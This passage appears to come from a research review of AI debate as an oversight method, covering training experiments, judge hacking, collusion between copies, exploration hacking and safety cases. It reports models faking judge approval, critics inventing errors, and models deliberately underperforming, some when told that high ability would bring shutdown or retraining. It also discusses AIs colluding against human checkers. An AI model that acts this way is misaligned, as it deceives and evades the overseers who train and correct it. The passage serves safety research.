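Some skills are also faster to learn than others. Kenton and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a fifth of the training problems. A model rewarded for correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on, while a model rewarded for convincing the judge showed a smaller gap. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If a trick works on the judge in all 1,000 problems and a mathematical technique is useful in 20, the model gets 50 times as much practice at the trick. A role that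 can win by tricks alone will therefore tend to improve faster than one that needs the mathematics.

When debaters share weights, each update that improves the critic also changes the proposer, and Kenton and colleagues warn that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Separate weights would avoid this but take twice the memory, and the debaters might no longer have the same knowledge.

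### How honest debaters could forget to refute lies

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that self-play might go round in a cycle:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Once both are honest, they forget how to point out lies.
3. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Suppose an honest debater beats a liar 90 per cent of the time, and each round of training without any lies reduces that figure by a twentieth of its current value. After 12 rounds the honest debater wins about 49 per cent of the time, so lying is again the better strategy, even though the two debaters have had identical weights throughout.

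Developers can sometimes prevent such cycles by keeping older versions of the model as opponents. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo trained against a pool of its older versions, though later versions of the program did well without one. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory for predicting when self-play will stabilize. They also noted that debate is safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and safer if they can defeat an opponent that suddenly starts lying. These goals conflict because debaters that are always honest get no practice at defeating liars.

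Training with a proposer and a critic partly avoids this problem because the proposer makes unintentional mistakes. If it gets a quarter of the problems wrong, the critic has a real error to find in a quarter of the debates. But practice on these errors may not prepare the critic for deliberately hidden ones, and the critic gets less practice as the proposer improves.

### Debate training on mathematics problems

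Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in both roles. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged throughout. Each debate had four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
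4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six verdicts favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy, but not to reward the debaters. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out test problems. The model they were training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

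For comparison, they also trained a proposer with the judge but no critic, and another whose reward depended on matching the true answer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they call this overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran the training three times without a critic, four times with one, and once with the true answers.

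Accuracy after the peak matters more, because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when to stop training. They need a method that doesn't make the model worse if they continue too long. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without one it fell even as the proposer's reward kept rising.

The proposer without a critic had learned judge hacking. It began adding comments to its solutions as if the judge or a critic had already approved them, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128 and added imaginary remarks from the judge and a critic praising its logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704,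 because the proposer had wrongly assumed that the last letter always arrives after lunch and is typed first.

Kenton and colleagues tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. If *TP* and *FP* are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, the coefficient is

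(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient equals 1 for a perfect judge and averages about 0 for one that guesses. If 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all of these and 5 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.87. If the proposer's tricks get 20 wrong answers accepted, it falls to 0.40. If the critic's tricks get 60 right answers rejected, and the judge rejects all the wrong ones too, it falls to 0.24. The coefficient therefore falls when either side hacks the judge. In training, it stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one.

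The benefit seems to come from an opponent whose job is to examine the answer, not from competition alone. In a preliminary test, the researchers showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The proposer hacked the judge faster than it did without a competitor.

### Capping the critic's words

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of the critic's critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour long critiques. In a separate post about the work, they say that accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's advantage to seeing the solution first and being able to adapt to it.

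They solved this with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, stated in the prompt and enforced with a penalty. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability and trained each role on about half of every batch. People had to adjust the game to balance the two sides, because shared weights alone were not enough.

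The critic still didn't become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. This happened both when its prompt told it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, and when its prompt told it to make the strongest case against the proposer. The critic sometimes quibbled about the wording of a problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but the judge usually rejected these complaints.

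It also found real errors. In one debate, the proposer minimised an expression by using a value the variables could never produce. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge checked it and ruled against the proposer. A limit of 100 words was enough for this error but may be too short for a subtler one, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a serious drawback. In the physics debates at OpenAI, the honest debater had similarly struggled to explain a change of meaning in 250 characters.

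The post defends a one-sided critic. Developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic can argue against every answer, whether or not it is correct. It may lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers that survive the attack. The equal-capability reply is usually about an honest debater exposing a liar, but here an honest proposer must often defend itself against a dishonest critic. Training can still work, but only if correct answers survive more often than wrong ones.

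A rebuttal from the proposer can help when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Adding a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised its accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without a rebuttal. The rebuttals were crude, with capital letters and accusations against the critic. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge.

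### Comparing versions from different stages of training

It's impossible to tell from a steady win rate whether two debaters are still learning, because both may be improving at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired versions of the model from slightly different points in training, 5 per cent of the run apart. Newer proposers did better against a fixed critic until about 40 per cent of the way through training, while newer critics did better against a fixed proposer only for about the first 25 per cent. After that there was no consistent trend, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycles.

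So the critic stopped improving first, even though the two roles shared weights and received similar amounts of training. It may have run out of useful things to learn, or the word limit and the judge's weaknesses may have kept it from using any further skill.

These comparisons are some evidence against fast cycles, but they could miss a slow one. In a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, each new version beats the one before it, so comparing neighbouring versions makes going in circles look like progress. Comparing versions from much further apart would reveal the difference. The cycle that Irving and colleagues feared also involves a debater that starts lying after a long period of honesty. Researchers could test for this by pairing a critic from late in training with a proposer that has just begun to lie.

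### Prompting the debaters to mislead

At the start of training, Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed the prompt, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. With further training it stopped following the prompt, solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge.

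This result supports the equal-capability reply less than it may seem to. With the normal judge, the lying proposer also recovered when there was no critic, so the judge alone was enough to stop those lies from being rewarded. The critic's contribution was again to keep the judge reliable later on. Prompting a model to lie is also a mild form of misalignment, because training can easily teach the model to disregard the prompt. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training would be a harder test, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work.

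They also prompted both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer stopped lying, but the critic kept inventing errors until the end, and the judge kept believing it. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it had with an ordinary critic. The two roles probably diverged because the game rewards them differently. A wrong answer gives the critic a real error to attack, so the proposer tends to lose votes for it, while the critic gets votes for any successful attack, whether or not its claims are true.

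### Recognising errors and convincing the judge

A critic might fail because it can't recognise wrong answers or because it can't persuade the judge that they are wrong. Kenton and colleagues separated these possibilities in two further training runs. They stopped training the proposer and rewarded the critic using the true answers:

- In one run, the critic earned its reward by correctly classifying the proposer's answers as right or wrong.
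- In the other, it earned its reward by getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

The critic learned to classify answers reasonably well, including on new problems, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that its initial opinion may be too hard to change.

This is the most direct evidence from training that detecting a lie and winning the argument about it are separate skills. In the three-step model, training raised *d*, the chance of detecting the lie, much more easily than *s* × *j*, the combined chance of showing the flaw and getting the right ruling. A critic that recognised 95 per cent of wrong answers but convinced the judge about only half of them would succeed 47.5 per cent of the time, just below the 50 per cent needed to make honesty the better strategy.

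The critic without a word limit had quickly learned to win, but the critic rewarded for the truth was slow to learn to persuade. With this judge, winning seems to have been easier to learn than winning honestly. The comparison isn't exact, because the critics had different rewards and opponents, and the critic in the second run had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones. The critic that recognised wrong answers and the critic that had to persuade the judge also came from separate runs, so the experiment doesn't show that a single model knew an answer was wrong but failed to convince the judge.

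The judge's instructions may have made persuasion harder than it needed to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. In the theoretical versions of debate, a critic only needs to find one flaw. Here, a solution could contain an error and still reach the right answer, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself even after a critic exposed an error.

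### When the critic learns to discredit correct answers

Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B as proposer and critic on an easier set of mathematics problems, again with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and judge hacking got worse as training went on.

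Answers can improve even while the verdicts on them get worse. According to Arcadia Alignment, a research group that also tested debate in 2026, this is because the judge's verdicts only need to favour correct answers on average. Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but it still accepts them three times as often as wrong ones, so training continues to favour them.

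This works only while right and wrong answers are accepted at different rates. If the critic drives acceptance down to 1 per cent for every answer, right or wrong, the proposer has nothing to learn from. An unmatched critic can therefore be harmless for a while and then ruin the training, which would be hard to foresee from the proposer's accuracy alone.

### Improving each side separately

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment changed the strength of each debater separately without training any weights. For each question, the main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of every solution, and in some experiments 20 rebuttals to every critique. After reading each exchange, a weaker judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then simulate a stronger critic by favouring the critiques that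 lowered this probability most, and a stronger proposer by favouring the solutions that did best against the critic.

They controlled the pressure with a method called best-of-*n*, which draws *n* items at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. If *N* critiques rank from 1, the weakest, to *N*, the strongest, the chance of keeping the one with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

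With one draw from 50 critiques, the chance of keeping the strongest is 2 per cent. With ten draws, it rises to 18 per cent, and the chance of keeping one of the top five is 65 per cent.

The main experiment used 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong: programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even though the judge became more approving. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Strengthening the critic with best-of-ten selection barely changed accuracy. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs, where the proposer gained more from having longer to think.

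If this result carried over to training, debate would need a critic but not an especially skilled one, and equal capability would matter much less than the reply assumes. But Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence inconclusive. The method cost about $500 per question with rebuttals, so the sample was too small to detect small benefits from a stronger critic. The proposer may also have been under too little pressure for a stronger critic to make a difference.

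The average hides differences between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, strengthening the critic helped, because the stronger critiques more often contained a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and strengthening it made accuracy worse because more selection made the critiques more convincing without improving their evidence.

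One of the successful critiques also shows that a critique can persuade the judge even when its calculation is wrong. The program used a guessed formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a network. In a simple case, where the walk starts at a centre joined to two other points, the formula gives six moves. One critique also gave six and said the formula worked here, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59 per cent. Another critique gave four and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's figure fell to zero. The true answer is five: one move to reach the first outer point, one to return to the centre, and on average three more to reach the other outer point. The formula was therefore wrong, as the second critique said, but the judge missed the error in that critique's own number.

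A follow-up analysis suggests another reason why a stronger critic added so little. Averaging the judge's opinion over several ordinary critiques helped considerably. Picking the most damaging of the same number of critiques added little more, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from collecting several opinions about a solution, which doesn't require an especially capable critic.

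### Why the results differ

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with Wells and colleagues' results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions correctly, while the Gemini model still had much to learn in both roles. Wells and colleagues restricted the Qwen model's private reasoning, and Kenton and colleagues think they did this to leave the model room to improve.

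The difficulty of the questions also changes how often a critic can win honestly. If the proposer gets 95 per cent of answers right, a critic that attacks only real errors can win at most 5 per cent of debates, and it can win more only by discrediting correct answers. If the proposer gets 70 per cent right, the critic can honestly win up to 30 per cent, so looking for real errors is much more rewarding.

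The word limit may matter as much. Before Kenton and colleagues introduced it, their critic also dominated by exploiting the judge, on problems that were far from easy. Their successful result and the spurious criticisms in the Qwen experiment may therefore come from the same game, with and without effective restraint on the critic. But accuracy collapsed in the unrestrained Gemini experiments and rose in the Qwen experiment. Perhaps the Gemini critic won so completely that correct and wrong answers earned nearly the same reward, though neither experiment tested this.

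The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn were no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. But Arcadia Alignment found a fixed critic about as good as a stronger one. This may be partly because Arcadia's proposer couldn't learn either. The experiment used best-of-*n*, which only chooses among solutions the model already produces, separately for each question. In training, a proposer faces the same fixed critic thousands of times and can discover a trick that defeats it on every question. The need for a matched opponent would then appear only after long training, which a best-of-ten experiment can't reproduce.

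### What an even win rate shows

Earlier researchers had already trained debaters through self-play. Kenton and colleagues cite Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used two-answer questions from QuALITY, the collection of stories in the New York debates. Each debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The training method taught the model to prefer winning arguments over losing ones, and the judge became more accurate. The four studies matched different things:

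| Study | Weights | Training | Balance between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Same for both roles | Both roles, in similar amounts | Depended on a word limit for the critic |
| Wells and colleagues | Same model in both roles | Both roles | Critic exploited the judge |
| Arcadia Alignment | Same model in both roles | None, with selection applied to each role separately | Varied deliberately |
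| Arnesen and colleagues | Same model on both sides | Self-play | Each side argued for the wrong answer half the time |

None of the training experiments established that the honest debater was as skilled at refuting lies as the dishonest one was at telling them. An even win rate wouldn't establish this either, because two copies of a model that alternate going first in the symmetric 2018 game will each win half the time on average, whether they are good or bad at exposing lies, and even if they collude.

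When a proposer debates a critic, equal win rates may be a bad sign. With a perfect judge, the critic would win as often as the proposer is wrong. If the proposer is right 74.7 per cent of the time, the accuracy Kenton and colleagues reached, the critic should win 25.3 per cent of debates. If the critic won half, the judge would be rejecting at least 24.7 correct answers in every 100 debates. A developer who adjusted the rules until both sides won equally often would be training the model on those errors.

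The honest debater's win rate is more informative, and researchers can measure it when they assign one side to argue for a false answer. In a two-answer debate, it equals the judge's accuracy. The improvement Arnesen and colleagues reported therefore means self-play helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, at least on questions about stories. Kenton and colleagues didn't assign false answers in their main experiment because they wanted to find out whether debate would improve a model's own answers. To learn whether self-play also keeps an honest critic able to catch a skilled liar, they would have to reward a proposer for getting wrong answers accepted, train a critic against it, and see how often the critic still won.

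## Collusion and deliberate underperformance between copies of one model

Tests of how often a critic catches a skilled liar may understate the critic's ability. The equal-capability defense assumes that a debater able to expose a lie will do so, but two copies of a model might collude by letting each other's lies pass. A model might also engage in exploration hacking, withholding effort during training so that training never reinforces its skill at exposing lies.

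In the three-step model of a debate, the honest debater could then have a chance close to 1 of detecting the lie but close to 0 of showing the flaw, because it stays silent.

### Why opposed payoffs discourage collusion

Proponents of debate argue that the payoffs discourage collusion. One debater gains what the other loses, so a copy that stops colluding and exposes a lie improves its own payoff.

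Suppose two copies debate twice and take turns lying. If neither exposes the other's lie, each wins the debate in which it lies, for one win apiece. If each exposes the other's lie, and doing so wins the debate 80 per cent of the time, each still expects one win, 0.8 from the debate in which it is honest and 0.2 from the one in which it lies. Agreeing to stay quiet therefore gains them nothing, and a copy that breaks the agreement while its opponent keeps to it can expect 1.8 wins.

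Repeating the debate doesn't give debaters a reason to collude. In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who both keep quiet get shorter sentences than two who both confess, so players who meet repeatedly can have a reason to cooperate. Debaters divide a fixed number of wins, so they can't both gain by cooperating. Irving and colleagues note that, at optimal play, debaters who remember past debates do no better than if they treated each one separately.

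The protection against collusion disappears if developers reward both sides. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward. Without one, the debaters could agree on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

Having models oppose each other may make judges less accurate, however. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and either reach agreement or isolate the point in dispute. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this format, against 49.2 per cent with standard debate. But if both models were trying to mislead the judge, a cooperative format would give neither an incentive to expose the deception.

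### When debaters care about more than winning

The argument from payoffs assumes that a debater has no aim beyond winning. Let *v* be the value that a copy places on the judge accepting a false answer, where a win counts as 1, and let *e* be its chance of winning if it exposes the lie. Silence gives it *v*. Exposing the lie gives it

*e* + (1 − *e*)*v*,

because the judge may believe the liar anyway. Silence is better whenever *v* is greater than 1, however large *e* is. Making the opponent more capable raises *e* but leaves that threshold where it was. Equal capability is therefore no defence against a copy that would rather have the false verdict than the win.

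*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a mathematical model that even a debater that wants to win can pursue other aims and still win.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs secretly wants paperclips. Without needing to know what the checker wants, the designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it does better by approving a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another in the same way, but not with humanity, because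 people can't reason reliably about their code.

The plan he attacks has some intuitive appeal because AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably have goals that conflict with each other's. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes this point but argues that they would ally anyway. The staple-maker and the paperclip-maker can still both gain by splitting the universe at humanity's expense, and each would value its half more than any number of debate wins.

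Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not verify such a commitment, so his argument applies to systems well beyond that level. Copies of one model might be able to collude at a lower level of capability. The shared weights that make them equally capable also make them predictable to each other, so a copy deciding whether to expose a lie can expect the other to decide the same way in its position, without any exchange of messages.

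METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had coordinated with one another outside their instructions. The finding is only indirectly relevant to debate, because those agents were not opponents in a zero-sum game.

Training also works against collusion. If a copy wins even occasionally by exposing its opponent's lie, training makes it do so more often, whatever its other aims. Collusion can survive long training only through exploration hacking, where the copies avoid exposing each other so consistently that training has almost no examples to reinforce.

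### Letting debaters read each other's activations

If debaters can read each other's activations, as in a variant that Irving and colleagues considered, they become in effect one system competing against itself. Training has to treat the activations as fixed inputs, because otherwise one debater could learn to shape its own activations to change what the other does.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a stronger version in which debaters can use transparency tools to inspect each other's internals, including those of copies from earlier in the debate. A debater can win by presenting evidence of problematic thinking, so an opponent willing to report it would also have evidence to show the judge. The judge would still have to understand that evidence and trust that the presenter hasn't misread it.

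Neither version gives an unwilling opponent a reason to speak. Access to the other side's internals might even help the debaters collude, because Yudkowsky's bargain depends on each AI being able to verify what the other will do. It may be safer to give the activations to a separate monitor. If Bob's activations showed that he had noticed Alice's lie but he said nothing, developers would have evidence of collusion that the transcript alone could not provide. The Among Us experiments suggest that simple tools such as probes can detect some deception, though nobody trained those probes to recognise a debater that is keeping quiet.

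### Using different models

Developers could instead have two different models debate, perhaps from different companies. Neither model would have the other's weights, so neither could predict its opponent from what it would do itself, or check a promise by reading the opponent's code.

Using two different models loses the equal capability that Irving and colleagues get from shared weights. Suppose one model has an Elo rating of 1600 at both lying and catching lies, and the other has 1500 at both. The weaker model then catches the stronger one's lies 36 per cent of the time, while the stronger catches the weaker one's 64 per cent of the time. Averaged over both cases, the honest debater wins half the time, but the stronger model wins 64 per cent of the debates in which it lies, so training would push it towards lying.

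The models would also know different things, so one could lie about something the other never learned. A secret key gives someone who plants a hidden backdoor the same advantage. Using different models doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's argument either, because the designer and checker he describes are already different systems with incompatible goals. Using different models makes coordination harder when they cannot examine each other, but helps less against systems that could find another way to verify a bargain.

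Copies that developers have trained separately for a while fall in between. They keep most of their shared knowledge, but probably also most of any disposition that would lead them to collude.

### How a skill can escape training

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a critic exposes a lie in one debate out of ten, a group of eight attempts includes at least one exposure 57 per cent of the time. If it exposes a lie only once in a million debates, about one group in 125,000 includes an exposure, so training can almost never reinforce the behaviour.

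A critic that can't find lies would produce the same record as one that deliberately misses them. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines deliberate underperformance as a model almost never producing the behaviour that developers are trying to teach on some part of the training data, even though it can. Evidence that it can could be that the behaviour appears when someone rewords the prompt or slightly alters the weights.

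Jang and colleagues describe a partial form of deliberate underperformance, in which a model earns high rewards while avoiding particular strategies. In debate, a critic might win often by attacking honest mistakes but never expose a deliberate lie, and developers would not be able to tell from its win rate.

### What a safety case for debate has to assume

Buhl and colleagues sketch the safety case a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Here, the system is an AI company's research agent, which might sabotage its work, for example by producing false results. The agent works for around 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

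The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small after deployment, because debate training continues.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first two claims contain the assumptions about convergence, exploration and good play:

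| Assumption | Proposed support | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters of realistic size can play the game well | A proof that one side needs only polynomially more computation than the other | A polynomial amount can still be enormous |
| Training has converged | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | A model that withholds effort also stops improving |
| Training has found the best strategies overall, not just a local optimum | Simple games of the same kind have efficient solutions | Debate is far more complicated than those games |
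| The debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn more | An "exploration guarantee" | Nobody knows how to obtain one |
| Good play leads to true answers | A proof that debate matches an exhaustive examination of every argument, and trials of human judgement | Some truths may resist step-by-step argument, and judges may share a bias |

Buhl and colleagues call the lack of an exploration guarantee a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main way training could settle on the wrong strategies, but they describe this view as mostly a hunch. They set aside the more exotic danger that a model could manipulate the training algorithm, because they assume their agent is only slightly superhuman.

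One proposal for closing the gap is to sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives a lower bound on what further exploration should achieve. Another is to train a model to predict how much reward remains undiscovered. A third is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't leaving good strategies unused.

This last test assumes that Bob is trying. If he is a copy of Alice and also withholds effort, her reward will stay high even though she is underperforming. Developers would need an independent reason to trust Bob, or they would need to replace him with a different model, which again raises the question of whether the debaters are equally capable.

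An exploration guarantee would still be easier to define than an absence of scheming, because developers would only have to show that the model isn't passing up substantial reward, without defining scheming or looking for it. But this helps only if the reward favours true answers. The sketch uses an AI to simulate human judges because human time is limited, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this AI could collude with the model being trained and misrepresent human judgement.

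They wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind. The later protocol by Li and colleagues should make the claim about equilibrium easier to support, since neither debater has to adapt to the other. Debaters still need to explore, because they cannot learn the best strategy from rewards without trying it.

The fourth claim depends on copies not coordinating across separate runs. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, a run contains 1,000 actions, and 0.5 per cent of them are bad. An average run then has five bad actions. If these are independent, the chance that a run reaches 20 is below one in a million. If four runs could pool their bad actions, they would reach 20 slightly more than half the time. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that runs of one underlying system might coordinate without communicating.

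In May 2025, they concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They asked for models deliberately trained to withhold effort, so that researchers could test countermeasures on them.

### Whether models withhold effort

Earlier experiments on hidden abilities were fairly reassuring. According to Jang and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models in 2024 to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and reinforcement learning largely recovered the hidden ability. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several recovery methods and found that those based on further training generally worked best.

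Jang and colleagues made the test harder by training models to underperform deliberately. They used Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, and chose programming and biology tasks where it had room to improve. They then tried to recover its performance with reinforcement learning.

On one programming benchmark, a model that was only instructed to underperform returned to its normal level within 100 training steps, while the model that Jang and colleagues had trained to underperform stayed well below that level for more than 500. Similarly, the proposer that Kenton and colleagues prompted to lie soon stopped lying. On another programming benchmark, the model normally passed about 65 per cent of the tests, but only about 20 per cent in situations where it had learned to hold back. Reinforcement learning did little to improve a version strongly trained to hold back, but it doubled or tripled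 the score of a weakly trained version.

The biology results also varied. One version's score rose from 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, to over 50 per cent, while another didn't improve. A version with a search tool became more accurate in ordinary situations and less accurate where it had learned to hold back, although the training rewarded accuracy in both. A model can therefore learn normally from one part of its training while resisting another. Since the researchers instilled this resistance themselves, the experiments don't show that it would arise on its own.

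Jang and colleagues also tested leading models without training them to underperform. They told the models that showing high ability would lead to shutdown or retraining. With little further information, most models answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers for safety reasons. When the instructions also encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a way to underperform, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

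In a more realistic test, 12 models had to discover the facts about their training from files. Another model classified their responses, and it identified exploration hacking in these shares of the trials:

| Information in the files | Share of trials | Number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 23.3% | 56 |
| Partial | 18.8% | 45 |
| Minimal | 17.9% | 43 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously, and that the main obstacle is acting on a plan rather than thinking of one. Many models reasoned about the training but didn't act on that reasoning. Still, 43 trials out of 240 is well above zero, and the 13-trial difference between the most and least informed conditions could be due to chance. The models were only answering questions, so the test doesn't show whether any could sustain the behaviour through a real training run.

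The countermeasures worked well on the models trained to underperform. A monitoring model could distinguish them from weaker models performing at full ability. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the trained weights temporarily improved their performance, which wouldn't happen if they lacked the ability. Training on examples of good answers recovered the hidden skill within about 100 steps on the programming task, even though the examples came from a much smaller model. However, these models reasoned openly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues expect larger models to be capable of subtler strategies.

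Graded rewards also made resistance to training harder to maintain. When a task has several tests, some attempts pass more than others, and training can favor the better ones. A debate with a single win-or-lose verdict gives training fewer such differences to reinforce than the setup Kenton and colleagues used, in which a half-hearted refutation can earn partial credit across eight verdicts.

Training on examples is harder to apply to debate because the most important lies are ones nobody else can expose. Developers could plant known errors and compare how often a critic identifies them when asked privately with how often it exposes them in a debate. A large gap would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove that the critic was holding back. The critic might instead be struggling to convince the judge, which was the harder skill to train in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues.

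## Studies of the judge

A critic can fail to convince the judge because its case is weak or because the judge doesn't recognize a strong one. Even if both debaters are equally capable, do their best and don't collude, a less capable judge still decides who wins. In the three-step model, perfect debaters would raise *d* and *s* to 1, and the honest side would win only as often as the judge rules correctly.

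A judge can fail in three ways:

- The judge can't follow a correct refutation, or doesn't check it.
- The judge has a bias that favours the lie.
- The judge hears only true statements, but a debater has selected them to mislead.

An equally able opponent can simplify a refutation and bring up facts that the other side left out. It is less able to correct a judge's bias, because the same bias affects how the judge evaluates the opponent's arguments.

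### Checking the critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge in five combinations to see when a judge can use a refutation. In each, one model played both proposer and critic, so the two sides had identical weights. The questions were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge saw each problem and the proposed answer in full.

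The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it and decided whether to agree. Both then made two rounds of statements, and the judge said whether the solution was right. Neither side had to defend a view it didn't hold. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the proposer argued for its solution with no critic.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. For each category, the F1 score is

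2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the answers that the judge correctly put in the category, *FP* those it wrongly put there, and *FN* those it wrongly left out. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70 per cent. Its F1 score is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain over consultancy, in macro-F1 points | Correct verdicts the judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
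|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure.

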